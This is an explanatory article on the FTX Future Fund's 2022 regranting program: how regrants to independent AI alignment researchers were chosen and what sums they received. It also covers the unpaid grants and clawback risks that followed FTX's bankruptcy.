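# FTX Future Fund regrants to independent AI alignment researchers in 2022

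## How the regranting program worked and how recipients were chosen

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments in 2022, with the stated aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a former trader who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and who had set out as a young man to earn as much as he could and give it away. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions to the FTX Foundation, the charity that the fund was part of. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A later essay, *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, puts FTX's explicitly philanthropic giving at $190M. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

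At the end of February, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they would give out at least $100M that year and could in principle manage $1 billion. The team of four was Nick Beckstead (chief executive), Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They worked within effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and they announced and defended their decisions on its online forum. Their interests ranged from AI safety and pandemics to economic growth, and they had no dedicated officer for any of these fields. Four people could not find enough grants on their own to give away that much money, so they set out to test ways of having others find them. One was an open call for applications, and another was regranting, in which people outside the staff got budgets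 and recommended grants for the fund to check and pay.

Some regrants went to people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some of these people were independent researchers, meaning that a grant funded their own research and no university, company or institute employed them to do it. This work is cheap relative to a $100M fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker with no connection to FTX, has since estimated that $1M pays for roughly ten person-years of independent research and career transitions, or about $25,000 for three months of one person's time.

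### The path of a regrant

Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) laid out the rules in *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* on the day of the launch. They had already invited 21 regrantors. Others could apply for a budget by recommending at least one grant and filling in a short form, or they could nominate someone else. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead wanted good judges of people and projects, with wide networks and some drive, and they leaned toward people who did not already have easy access to funds. They warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would not get a budget. In a reply to critics shortly before its June update, the FTX Future Fund said it had partly randomized who took part, to make the program fairer and to lower the stakes for people who missed out.

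A regrant usually began when a regrantor found, or already knew, someone worth funding. The regrantor handled all dealings with that person, agreed on the work, settled on an amount and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff then checked whether the project could do harm, whether the regrantor had a conflict of interest, and whether the grant fit the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) also lists effects on the community among the checks. If staff found no problems, they approved the grant, usually within 72 hours, and the fund paid the recipient. The fund gave regrantors some written guidance but did not help them find or supervise recipients. Regrantors were not employees and could not speak for the fund.

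The FTX Future Fund told its critics that its process for regrants was mainly about avoiding downsides, with optional suggestions for improving a grant. Staff did not have to judge the quality of the research, so a regrant to an alignment researcher could go through on one outsider's opinion. In the open call, by contrast, two people read every application, and most of the successful ones also went to two or more experts in the field.

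The program also had grant recommenders, who could propose grants through a short form and got some deference but had no budget. Greg Colbourn described this role in a comment on Deogin's *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (2022), which appeared the week after FTX failed. He called himself a regranter, but in the fund's terms he was a recommender because he had no budget. The fund approved 11 of his 21 recommendations, or 52% by number but, by his count, only 32% by value. The rejected proposals were therefore more than twice as large on average as the accepted ones. As Colbourn understood it, people with budgets faced a lower bar.

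Another commenter, Neel Nanda, had cited the regranting program as a reason not to say that very few people controlled the Future Fund. Colbourn replied that regrantors had influence but not control, because the fund could veto any regrant. The fund did have that power, but it said it rarely found anything objectionable, so it is less clear how much the veto mattered in practice. Charlie Guthmann, whom a regrantor had approached, added that this regrantor seemed stressed and was mostly trying to guess what the staff would approve. Guthmann said he had talked to only one regrantor. If others behaved the same way, the staff's tastes were shaping the choice of recipients well before the staff saw any recommendation.

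### How much money, and how many people chose

The pilot began in late February with about 20 people. In early April, the fund expanded it to more than 100 regrantors and more than 50 or 60 recommenders (the June update includes both figures for recommenders). Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more toward the low end. In February, the fund had planned budgets of at least $250,000. It set aside more than $100M for the trial, which was to last until about the start of October.

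By mid-June regrantors had made 168 regrants worth about $31M. Eleven large regrants accounted for $23M of that. Beckstead and colleagues reported that more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. If there were not many more than 100 regrantors, about fifty people, with some help from recommenders, had chosen every recipient by then.

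The Future Fund reserved $100M for regrantors and recommenders to draw on, and by mid-June they had made regrants worth $31M. Beckstead and colleagues did not say how much of the $31M recipients had already received. Manifund, a grantmaking site that later adopted the model and published its regrantors' names, wrote that the Future Fund ended up distributing about $100M over the program's six months, which does not fit the fund's own numbers. The June update also gives a figure of $132M, but this covers all 262 of the fund's grants and investments, including the open call and $73M that staff gave out directly.

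Regrantors could have caught up, since a program with many idle budgets has room to speed up. But they would have needed to grant nearly $70M between mid-June and the end of September, more than double their pace over the previous three and a half months. The simpler explanation is that somebody mistook the budget for the amount spent.

### Choosing a person

Regranting was meant to reach people whom large funders miss. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead asked regrantors for grants the staff would probably not have found. Two of the kinds they listed apply directly to individual researchers: finding talented, promising people and helping them get started, and using local knowledge, such as an easy chance to support someone in the regrantor's network. An alignment researcher who has worked beside a student for a summer knows things about that student that an application form would not show.

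This raises the worry that regrantors would fund their friends. At the launch, a commenter called A_donor, who funded alignment work privately, asked whether the screening for conflicts of interest would rule out grants to people a regrantor knew. A_donor wrote that such a rule would have blocked several of their own most promising grants. Aschenbrenner answered that regrantors could fund people they knew, and that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective. Regrantors had to disclose any conflict of interest, but only to the fund, which might then refuse the grant.

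The fund also paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later chose to support the projects they had started. Regrantors who did well could get a bigger budget too. Neither of the fund's posts gives a rate, so it is hard to judge how strong the incentive was. Regrantors had a reason to approve marginal projects, because they were paid for volume, and to favor projects the staff would like, because they were paid for later support. One of Manifund's founders, in the comments on *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, suspected that the scheme had bad incentives and looked bad, and Manifund started with unpaid volunteers. Still, the pay did not lead to a rush of grants, as more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had not made any by June.

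Only one individual's selection is documented in any detail. A regrantor found a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, thought it was promising, and wrote to him offering to fund him to work full time on biosecurity policy. Leach had a job offer from a law firm that he had to answer soon. The fund approved the regrant within 24 hours, and he took up biosecurity work, with $175,000 to fund his research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

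Leach's case shows how the program was meant to work. He had not applied for anything, the regrantor judged him on a piece of written work, and the quick answer was decisive. But the case was in biosecurity, Leach had a host institution, and his regrant was the largest of more than 30 for training and career changes, the smallest of which was $1,450. Beckstead and colleagues also chose the case as their example of why speed mattered. They named a few individuals who received money for alignment or AI safety research but did not describe how any regrantor had found them.

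No regrantor seems to have published an account of choosing an alignment researcher. Colbourn gave his approval rate but not the names or fields of the people he recommended. The June update quotes several regrantors anonymously. One said the most valuable part of the role was looking at other people's work with more agency, encouraging them to start projects or nudging them to change careers. That sounds like how Leach was approached, but it doesn't explain what made one person seem more promising than another.

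The fund describes one form of screening for all regrants, so the procedure was presumably the same for an alignment researcher as for Leach. But regrantors may have judged recipients in different ways. They may have read people's papers, taken a friend's word, or paid somebody they had worked alongside, all of which the rules allowed.

### The dispute over anonymity

The fund never planned to name its regrantors. Aschenbrenner said so within days of the launch, when a commenter asked whether there would be a list. An argument about this began in July in the comments on the June update, after a commenter named quinn asked for a way to find regrantors interested in a given problem and get their email addresses.

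Jeff Kaufman guessed at the reasons for refusing to publish a list of regrantors. He wrote that regranting was meant to let people use what they already knew, not to deputize them to process applications, and that a public list would bring them more requests than they could handle. Ryan Carey thought a list would make the system easy to game and leave it open to single regrantors funding projects that did more harm than good. Another commenter, Gavin, imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's entire blog to tailor a proposal to that person. He also worried that publicly named regrantors would find that any new acquaintance might be after money, and said a former grantmaker had told him that the flattery was part of why they had moved on.

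These are good reasons, and they come from people who knew the community well. But Gavin also saw drawbacks to secrecy, though he thought them smaller than those of publicity. He listed nepotism, too little accountability, and the effort people would spend socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting the right person. The open call had until then balanced the private regrantors, he said, and he wanted to know how the fund would now reach new or peripheral applicants.

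The program's weak point was that somebody with an alignment project and no connections had no form to fill in and no way of finding out whom to ask. The open call had closed on March 21, and the fund had no plans to run another in the next couple of months. In October a commenter, Carson Jones, asked whether people seeking money could approach regrantors at all, and suspected from the secrecy that they could not. They could still apply to the LTFF, as another commenter, Linch, urged people to do. The LTFF's existence also helped to persuade aogara, who had first argued for a middle way with some publicity, that the policy was reasonable. But this defense relies on a different fund, with different money, to look after the people the program left out. Gavin's own compromise, in which a regrantor could post an anonymous description of what they wanted to fund with a form attached, would have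 taken little effort.

Keeping regrantors' names secret also weakened accountability. Regrantors could fund acquaintances, and the main check on favoritism was the disclosure of conflicts. Without names, nobody outside the fund could compare regrantors with recipients to see whether that check had worked. A commenter on the fund's earlier reply to its critics had made a related complaint, that it is hard to criticize grants when so many are undisclosed. The arguments that Kaufman, Carey and Gavin made for secrecy applied to people with money to give, who might be flattered or lobbied. Once the budgets were gone, those arguments no longer gave much reason to withhold the names.

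### The fund's own verdict

Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about any other way of giving they had tested. Most of the regrants seemed to be opportunities they would otherwise have missed, and seemed about as good as the projects they were funding by other means. Few looked wasteful. They had screened out a few proposals that looked harmful or inappropriate, and acknowledged that their caution might have made them miss some good ones. There had been little quarreling over who had a budget. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

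They were more careful about whether the program was bringing in new people and setting them to useful work, the question that matters most for independent researchers. They saw promising signs but said it was too early to tell. They wrote that much of the movement of people into new work came from the many regrants under $50,000 to people who were learning skills or changing careers.

Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured in dollars, without deferring so much to the regrantor. This is less reassuring about the people who received small regrants than it looks, because regrants under $50,000 totaled only about $2M out of $31M. The staff could have had doubts about every one of those and still have reported 80%.

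Readers of the update also questioned the method. The fund thought the open call had given less than half as much value for the time spent as regranting, and Dominik Peters asked whether this comparison counted regrantors' hours. Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone could compare the two fairly, because an open call also takes up the time of all the applicants. Parker Whitfill suggested using the random element in the choice of regrantors to learn which kinds of grantmaker made better grants. This would have meant assessing the projects a few years later, including the ones the fund had rejected.

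In June, the full program had been running for only about ten weeks, so there were almost no results to assess. A researcher who received three months' pay in April would still have been working when the fund counted its regrants. The praise was for the process and came from the people who had designed it. They promised a more systematic review of the process and the grants after the trial ended in October, but the fund's team resigned in November.

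## What the public list shows about sums and purposes

Alongside the June update, the fund published a page giving the recipient, the sum and a sentence or two about the purpose of each regrant it chose to list. Seven of the listed regrants went to named individuals for research on AI alignment or AI safety. In the table, "compute" means the computing power needed for experiments, and the monthly rate is the sum divided by the number of months, where the fund gave one.

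| Recipient | Sum | Period | Per month | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Xu | $50,000 | Six months | $8,333 | Research on AI safety |
| Aidan O'Gara | $46,000 | Not given | – | Salary, compute and a scholarship for an undergraduate working on language model safety and career development |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Four months | $10,650 | Salary and compute for research on AI alignment |
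| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Three months | $12,500 | Research on AI safety |
| Evan R. Murphy | $30,000 | Six months | $5,000 | Research on interpretability |
| Aaron Scher | $28,500 | A summer | – | Research on AI alignment in Berkeley |
| Kris Shrishak | $28,000 | Not given | – | Research on how cryptography might apply to AI safety |

The seven regrants total $262,600, with a median of $37,500 and a mean of about $37,514. The largest is less than twice the smallest.

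Someone else might count eight or ten grants. The fund also listed $200,000 for a mathematician to work with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy on her learning-theoretic approach to AI safety. That money paid one person's salary for 18 months to three years, but it went through an organization called ALTER, and the fund did not name the mathematician. Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology, received $380,000 for work on existential risk and AI that included supervision and policy. Aryeh Englander and Sammy Martin shared $272,000 with a consulting firm and one or two assistants to build a quantitative model of AI risk. The table omits these three grants because none is a small sum for one person's own research.

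### What a month of research cost

Kwa's monthly rate was two and a half times Murphy's. Peng's rate is hard to compare with either because the fund didn't say how much of it was for compute. If Scher's summer grant covered three months, he got $9,500 a month.

For the four people whose grants list a period in months, the fund agreed to a total of $160,100 for 19 months of work, or about $8,400 a month. The LTFF later estimated that $1M would fund ten person-years, which comes to $8,333 a month, exactly Xu's rate. There are only four cases, and the LTFF's estimate also covers career transitions, but this evidence suggests that regrantors paid individuals roughly what another funder would expect to pay, even though they could set the amounts themselves.

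It is less clear why the rates differed so much. Earning power does not seem to explain the difference, because Murphy had been a software engineer at Google and got the lowest rate of the four. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists his location as Vancouver, while Kwa's lists Berkeley, so the cost of living may have contributed. Murphy may also have asked for less or worked fewer hours. The fund did not publish budgets, and a sum described as supporting "research" could have been meant to cover rent, taxes, travel or a laptop.

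### What the money was for

For Xu, Kwa, Peng and Scher, the fund gave no topic beyond the name of the field. It was much more specific about a $50,000 prize for a competition on detecting trojans, the same amount as Xu's six-month grant. It explained that entrants would have to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behavior under unknown conditions. The fund seems to have been paying the four researchers for their time more than for defined projects.

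The June update supports this reading. In it, Beckstead and colleagues presented Peng's and Kwa's regrants as examples of "talent development and career transition", although the regrants page describes both simply as support for research. If three months' pay was meant to help someone find out whether they were suited to alignment research, the lack of a paper at the end would not make the regrant a failure.

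Scher's case is similar. He later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to MIRI's profile *Aaron Scher*, he finished a psychology degree at Pitzer College in 2022, spent a year learning skills and helping to grow the field, and started independent alignment research in the summer of 2023. The fund had described its regrant as paying for a summer of alignment research, apparently the summer of 2022. Both accounts can be right if he spent that first summer mostly on training, as someone just out of a psychology degree probably would.

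Murphy's purpose was more definite. It was interpretability, the study of what happens inside machine learning systems, which he was already writing about that spring. In February the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had published a list of research questions, including what well-scoped research would be most useful for alignment. In *New series of posts answering one of Holden's "Important, actionable research questions"*, Murphy (2022) announced in May that he had spent a couple of months on an answer. He argued for interpretability, and in his main post he analyzed seven scenarios in which it might help to solve the alignment problem. A regrantor could therefore have judged him on published work, much as another regrantor had judged Leach in biosecurity, but it is not known whether this happened.

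Shrishak's regrant also had a narrow topic, the use of cryptography in AI safety research. O'Gara's regrant covered several things in one sum, including a scholarship, so it partly paid for education.

### How many were independent

Murphy fits the strict definition of an independent researcher because no institution employed him to do the work. His profile lists independent alignment research after he left Google, and his May post seems to follow his own agenda. Scher probably also fits, since he graduated that year and MIRI's profile lists no employer before he joined its staff in 2024.

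O'Gara was affiliated with a university as an undergraduate, though the regrant paid him a separate salary. Kwa's independence is less clear. He had studied computer science at Caltech and worked at MIRI, according to the profile *Thomas Kwa* from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, where he later worked. In his forum profile, he described himself as a research contractor on Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI. Neither profile gives dates for the MIRI work. If it overlapped with the three months his regrant covered, he was not strictly independent.

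The fund gave no affiliation for Xu, Peng or Shrishak, but it named a university for Häggström and for Joshua Greene of Harvard, whose regrant was for a quiz to reduce partisanship. This suggests that it named an institution when the institution would handle the money or host the project. Recipients listed without an institution may still have belonged to one. The fund described O'Gara as an undergraduate without naming his university, and a doctoral student or an employee could also have taken a regrant in their own name.

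Of the seven recipients, Murphy was independent, Scher very likely was, O'Gara was not, and the other four could be either. Counting all seven as independent would overstate how much of this money went to people working outside institutions.

### A small part of the money

A copy of the regrants page dated July 27, 2022 lists 46 regrants worth about $14.5M. It includes six of the seven (Murphy's is missing), which total $232,600, or 1.6% of the listed money.

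The largest regrant on the page was $5M to Ought, a nonprofit research lab building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund counted this as alignment work because Ought was trying to extend human supervision of AI by supervising the process a system follows. Ought's regrant was about 19 times as large as the seven regrants to individuals combined. At the average rate for the four people above, it would have paid for 49 years of one person's research.

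Other AI regrants funded group programs and prizes. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students for nine weeks. At full funding and enrollment, that is $4,900 per student for the nine weeks, slightly less than Murphy received for one month. Another $250,000 went to prizes for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

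AI was the program's biggest category by mid-June, with 60 of the 168 regrants and $11M of the $31M. Ought accounts for nearly half of that $11M. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the Future Fund donated about $32M to AI safety across all its giving, excluding anything after August 1. The seven regrants would be about 0.8% of that.

### What the fund left off the page

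These percentages cover only the regrants that the fund listed, and it left most of its regrants off the list. The next table compares the totals in the June update with those in the July copy.

| Size of regrant | Made by mid-June | On the July copy |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110, about $2M | 13, about $0.4M |
| $50,000 to under $500,000 | 47, about $7M | 28, about $4.5M |
| $500,000 or more | 11, about $23M | 5, $9.5M |
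| All | 168, about $31M | 46, about $14.5M |

Some of the 46 may date from after mid-June, in which case the page covered even less than the table suggests. The gap is widest for small regrants, of which the fund listed about one in eight. For independent researchers, the gap also matters most at this size, because 110 of the Future Fund's 119 grants and investments under $50,000 were regrants and six came from the open call.

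The smallest regrant on the July copy is $25,000, for a nuclear risk expert to write forecasting questions. Beckstead and colleagues reported more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. None of these is on the July copy. Twenty of them would have cost between $60,000 and $400,000 in total, which could be less than the seven listed regrants or much more, but they easily outnumber the seven. The typical person with a regrant to work on AI safety may well have been a student who received a few thousand dollars for the summer and whose name the fund never published.

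This makes the median of $37,500 a poor guide to small regrants in general. The 13 small ones on the July copy average about $34,000, while all 110 average about $18,000. The other 97 average roughly $16,000, though the fund's $2M total is rounded, so the average could be anywhere from $11,000 to $21,000. The listed researchers got about twice as much as the usual recipient of a small regrant, and their funding probably covered a longer period.

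The public list leaves out six of the 11 largest regrants, worth around $13.5M in total, so a decision not to list regrants under $25,000 could explain only some of the omissions. Some recipients may have asked for privacy, or the fund may have been waiting to announce certain grants. The fund does not seem to have published a rule for what it listed.

Roughly 40 AI regrants are missing from the July copy. About 20 of the 46 regrants on it are mainly about AI, while the fund's own total for mid-June was 60. Student grants could make up half or more of the missing 40. The rest might include grants to more people like Kwa and Xu, or to organizations, contests and retreats. The estimate of 40 could be off by several because the fund's categories may differ from a reader's.

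### The surviving copies

The fund's website stopped working in December 2022. In *FTX Future Fund's website is down*, vipulnaik (2022) reported that every page was returning an error and that the Internet Archive's last working capture was from December 12. A copy remained on the site of the company that seems to have designed the original, but a commenter, Aleks_K, pointed out that it was out of date. Its grants page was last updated in June, whereas the final version of the official site dated from September and showed a higher total.

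That September revision probably added Murphy's regrant, which would explain why the July copy lacks it. The July copy can therefore confirm the sums for the other six but not for him.

A few days later Smith (2022) asked, in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants that were made*, whether the archived lists were close to complete. Smith had found an October 24 capture of the regrants page and expected it to list more. Marcus Abramovitch replied that he was pretty sure these were all the grants the fund had made, and calculated a total of $132,745,920. His total is very close to the $132M the fund had reported in June, but the fund kept making grants after June, so a complete list should have come to more. Smith's suspicion that the lists were incomplete fits the record much better, at least for regrants, since the July copy has 46 and the fund had already counted 168.

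The July copy also dates every entry July 27, which must be when somebody copied the page. That date doesn't show when a regrantor recommended a grant, when the fund approved it, or when the work began. Peng's and Kwa's regrants are in the June update, so the fund had made them by the end of June. The list gives no start date for Xu's six months.

The fund named no regrantors on the page and gave no reasons for choosing one person over another. It worded nearly every entry in the future tense ("will support"). An entry is therefore good evidence that the fund had decided to pay someone, but it does not show that the money arrived.

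## Unpaid promises and demands for repayment after the collapse

The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of those it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. New managers took over the bankrupt companies, known together as the FTX estate, and began gathering assets to repay customers and other creditors.

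The fund had promised some recipients money but not yet paid them, and they lost income they had counted on. Others had received their money and spent all or part of it. They had to worry about a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed.

### Money that never came

The best-documented unpaid grant is that of Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 for tuition and living costs, according to the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). He started in October 2022 without the money, expecting it to arrive before his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until January 31 to find another source. He couldn't, and he left on February 1, with his place on hold for the rest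 of the academic year.

Kettnaker's grant was for a degree, and it was probably not a regrant, since he had applied for it. No independent alignment researcher seems to have published a similar story. The regranting trial was due to end around the start of October, so the fund should have approved most regrants at least five weeks before it failed. Many of those recipients had probably received their money before it failed. But as in Kettnaker's case, a recipient could start work well before the fund paid, and a researcher living on a three-month grant would have had less time than he did to find replacement funding.

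People with unpaid grants could try to claim the money as creditors. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), written within days of the bankruptcy filing by the managing counsel of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, explained that a recipient with a binding agreement might count as an unsecured creditor, meaning one with no claim on any particular asset. It also warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors. The agreement had to be binding, and a promise to make a gift is often not an enforceable contract.

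### Which payments the estate could reclaim

US bankruptcy law lets an estate undo certain payments a company made before it failed. One kind of claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, a period that began on August 13, 2022 for FTX. The Department of Justice's *Avoidance Powers* lists what the estate must show, including that the company was insolvent and was paying a creditor for a debt it already owed. The rule stops a failing company from paying a favored lender in full while the others get little. It is hard to apply to grants because the fund owed a researcher nothing until it chose to support them, although the estate could argue that a signed grant agreement created a debt.

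Open Philanthropy's counsel thought the estate would probably ask recipients from those 90 days to return some or all of the money. According to a commenter's notes from a call, other lawyers thought these claims were very unlikely to apply to the fund's recipients. Another commenter pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter costs little to send and the estate's lawyers might send one even if they doubted they would win in court.

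The other kind of claim, for a "fraudulent transfer", covers payments made up to two years before the filing. All the Future Fund's grants fell within this period. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the estate can recover a payment if the company made it intending to defraud its creditors. Even if nobody intended fraud, the estate can recover a payment if the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time or in certain other kinds of financial trouble.

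The U.S. Code also sets a deadline for bringing these claims, generally two years from the start of the case, so the FTX estate had until November 2024 to sue over a regrant paid in, say, July 2022. This deadline is separate from the two-year period above, which ran backward from November 2022 and determined which payments the estate could challenge.

Demand letters and negotiations did not extend the estate's deadline to sue. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, recipients should be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline during negotiations. A commenter in New Zealand was less sure about recipients abroad, because the estate might be able to use local law, and New Zealand allows six years. The commenter still thought the risk was mostly hypothetical, because FTX's American lawyers were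 unlikely to hire New Zealand lawyers to recover one person's salary.

### Whether research counts as value

Under the U.S. Code, someone who received a fraudulent transfer in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave the bankrupt company value in exchange. A researcher who took a regrant in the summer of 2022 would probably have had little trouble showing good faith, but showing value is much harder. The law defines value as property, or as paying off or securing a debt. A landlord gave FTX the use of an office, but an alignment researcher produced at most a paper that anyone could read.

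Commenters on *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* discussed whether recipients could defend against the 90-day claims by arguing that FTX had received value for its money. One doubted that charitable work would count, because it puts no money back into the company. Another replied that courts usually presume a company's decisions to be rational, so FTX might have gained something from its giving, if only a better reputation. Someone else, who was not a lawyer but had dealt with the bankruptcy, argued that FTX's companies had wanted the work done and got what they paid for. This person also said that most disputes depend on what both sides think one judge in Delaware would decide.

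The reputation argument is weaker for small regrants, since the fund never listed most of them.

The law's exception for charitable gifts would not have helped independent researchers, because it covers only gifts from a natural person to a qualifying charity or religious body. Their regrants were company money going to individuals. The money had also passed through the FTX Foundation, and another defense protects people who receive money second hand, but it too requires them to have given value.

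### The case of a $37,500 regrant

A researcher who received $37,500, the median of the seven listed regrants, in June 2022 might have had $7,500 left when FTX failed. The payment would have been too early for the 90-day rule but well within the two-year period. The estate could have sued for the full $37,500, because having spent the money is not in itself a defense. The researcher could have argued that they took the money in good faith and did the work, but the outcome in court would have been uncertain.

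If the estate's lawyers cost $1,000 an hour, the whole regrant would pay for 37.5 hours of their time. In that time they would have to trace the money to FTX, file the suit, argue about value and collect from somebody who might have little money. With an even chance of winning, the estate could expect to lose money if the suit took more than about 19 hours. If it could collect only the unspent $7,500, it would lose money after 7.5 hours even if it were certain to win.

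Fighting would have made little sense for the researcher either. At $500 an hour, 15 hours of legal help would cost as much as the unspent $7,500, so a researcher who got a demand letter might have preferred to pay. If each letter took the estate an hour, it would cover the cost of the letters as long as one in seven people in this position returned the $7,500. On these assumptions, it was rational for the estate to write to small recipients but not to sue them.

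### Whom the estate pursued

FTX set up a process for returning money voluntarily, and Howcroft reports that in February 2023 it asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month or risk legal action. The request did not mention the Future Fund. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised recipients to get a written release of claims in exchange, since they might otherwise face another demand for the same money. Open Philanthropy also took applications from grantees who wanted to set aside their FTX money to return it.

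A student in the US who had received more than $150,000 told Howcroft they were trying to return it. The student believed, based on the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That seems high, because the fund had counted only 119 grants and investments under $50,000 by mid-June.

Bankruptcy lawyer Mark Felger told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2M had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter by April 2023, and many planned to wait.

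The court later appointed an examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) describes how the estate's lawyers tried to recover donations. They gave Cleary a list of more than 1,200 donations. They had started with the largest and worked down, then brought in a second law firm to help with smaller ones. In all, they contacted over 300 non-profits, which had together received more than $200M. By March 2024, the estate had collected about $70M from over 50 of them without going to court, an average of roughly $1.4M each.

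The lawyers concluded that, for the smallest donations, further action would probably cost more than it recovered. This is the best evidence that independent researchers were fairly safe. However, Cleary gives no figure for "smallest", and the passage is mainly about non-profits, so the list may not have included every regrant to an individual.

A week after Cleary filed his report, a lawyer at Open Philanthropy wrote about this passage on the Effective Altruism Forum. The lawyer knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and was unsure how much the finding should reassure them. Six of the seven listed researchers had received less than $50,000. Both accounts could be accurate, since the estate may have sent the letters before deciding that small donations were not worth more effort, or sent them because letters cost so little.

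However, the estate sometimes pursued small sums. Digital Money Box's *FTX Updates Settlement Terms for 'Small Estate Claims' after US Trustee's Disapproval* reports that in August 2023 the estate was seeking permission to settle small claims, meaning those up to $7M, in bulk. The estate said this would spare the court potentially thousands of separate motions. In November 2024 it settled 27 claims against recipients of political donations. Cryptopolitan's *FTX recovers $14.5 million from settlement of 27 small claims* lists returns of $7,500 from the Vermont Democratic Party and $2,900 from a congressional campaign. The first amount matches the unspent money in the imaginary case. Settling in bulk made such sums worth collecting, at least from political groups, which may have been eager to return the money.

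No suit or settlement involving an individual alignment researcher seems to have become public. The estate filed some 25 lawsuits shortly before the deadline, but the defendants named in The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim* (2024) include the financier Anthony Scaramucci and the developers of a video game. A small settlement could more easily have escaped notice than a suit, which would be in the court record, so the lack of known settlements is weaker evidence that there were none.

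The estate sued two individuals from the FTX Foundation, Nick Beckstead and a former employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, over more than $71M in investments in and donations to life sciences companies. The case did not involve grants for their own research. By the time of Cleary's report, the estate had settled with everyone except Bankman-Fried.

Large charities had a harder time. *Habryka's quick takes* reported that the US arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, had asked the court to approve a settlement returning all $22.5M it received from FTX in 2022. In May 2024 the estate sued a Berkeley non-profit for about $5M, according to *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (Lever, 2024). Most of that money had gone to Lightcone Infrastructure, which works on the AI Alignment Forum. Lightcone said it had spent nearly all of its grants by the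 time FTX collapsed. It had offered about $700,000, most of what it had left, but the estate had turned this down. So the estate pursued even money that had been spent when the sum was large enough to be worth a lawsuit.

### Elizabeth Van Nostrand's leftover money

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher, wrote the fullest account by a recipient of a small regrant, *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*. She says she received two grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers, or assistants to help them. The grants were not for alignment research, but she received close to what the listed alignment researchers did and was in the same legal position.

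By the time FTX failed, she had spent about 80% of the money on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out, leaving roughly $6,600. She stopped work on the project when the rumors about FTX began, then waited for the estate to contact her. One email claimed to come from the estate, but it looked like a scam, so she ignored it and heard nothing more. After the deadline for suing passed in November 2024, she did nothing for a few months. Everyone she knew was keeping their money and seemed confident this was fine.

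She could not imagine justifying this to a stranger. For months she wrote to the address the estate had set up for voluntary returns, but she got no reply. In her essay, she said she would wait another month and then donate the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity. According to a later note, she sent the donation on October 17, 2025. The estate failed to collect a few thousand dollars from someone who was asking to pay, which makes it more plausible that it had lost interest in sums of this size.

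Van Nostrand compares a prosperous economy in which strangers can trust one another to a goose that lays golden eggs, and says that every theft poisons the goose a little. She argues that most thieves want money for themselves, so taking it back is enough of a deterrent. But she believes that FTX's executives stole at least partly to fund good causes, so denying them what they wanted means not spending the stolen money on those causes. Before the collapse, her regrantor had said she could redirect the leftover money to anything reasonable, and she had plenty of projects waiting. She decided that using FTX's money for one of them would reward the theft.

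This is also why she chose Feeding America. She wanted a cause that FTX had shown no interest in and where she knew nobody. She first looked for a way to fund investigative reporting on cryptocurrency, but found no one suitable who would take a large donation. She answered the objection that the estate would more than repay customers by saying that it was valuing their holdings at the time of the bankruptcy, and that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold.

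She did not think people should return what they had already earned or spent. She counted taxes due on a grant as spent, even if the recipient had not yet paid them. FTX had told her she owed no tax on her grant, which in hindsight she considered the clearest sign that something was wrong. She knew a woman who had quit her job and moved to another country because of FTX money, and she counted the cost of moving home as spent too. She wrote that people who still had money but could not give it up without great hardship should not ruin their lives over it, though they should think about what would make the right choice easier next time. She gave herself little credit for her own choice, because freelancing had left her with savings and other clients.

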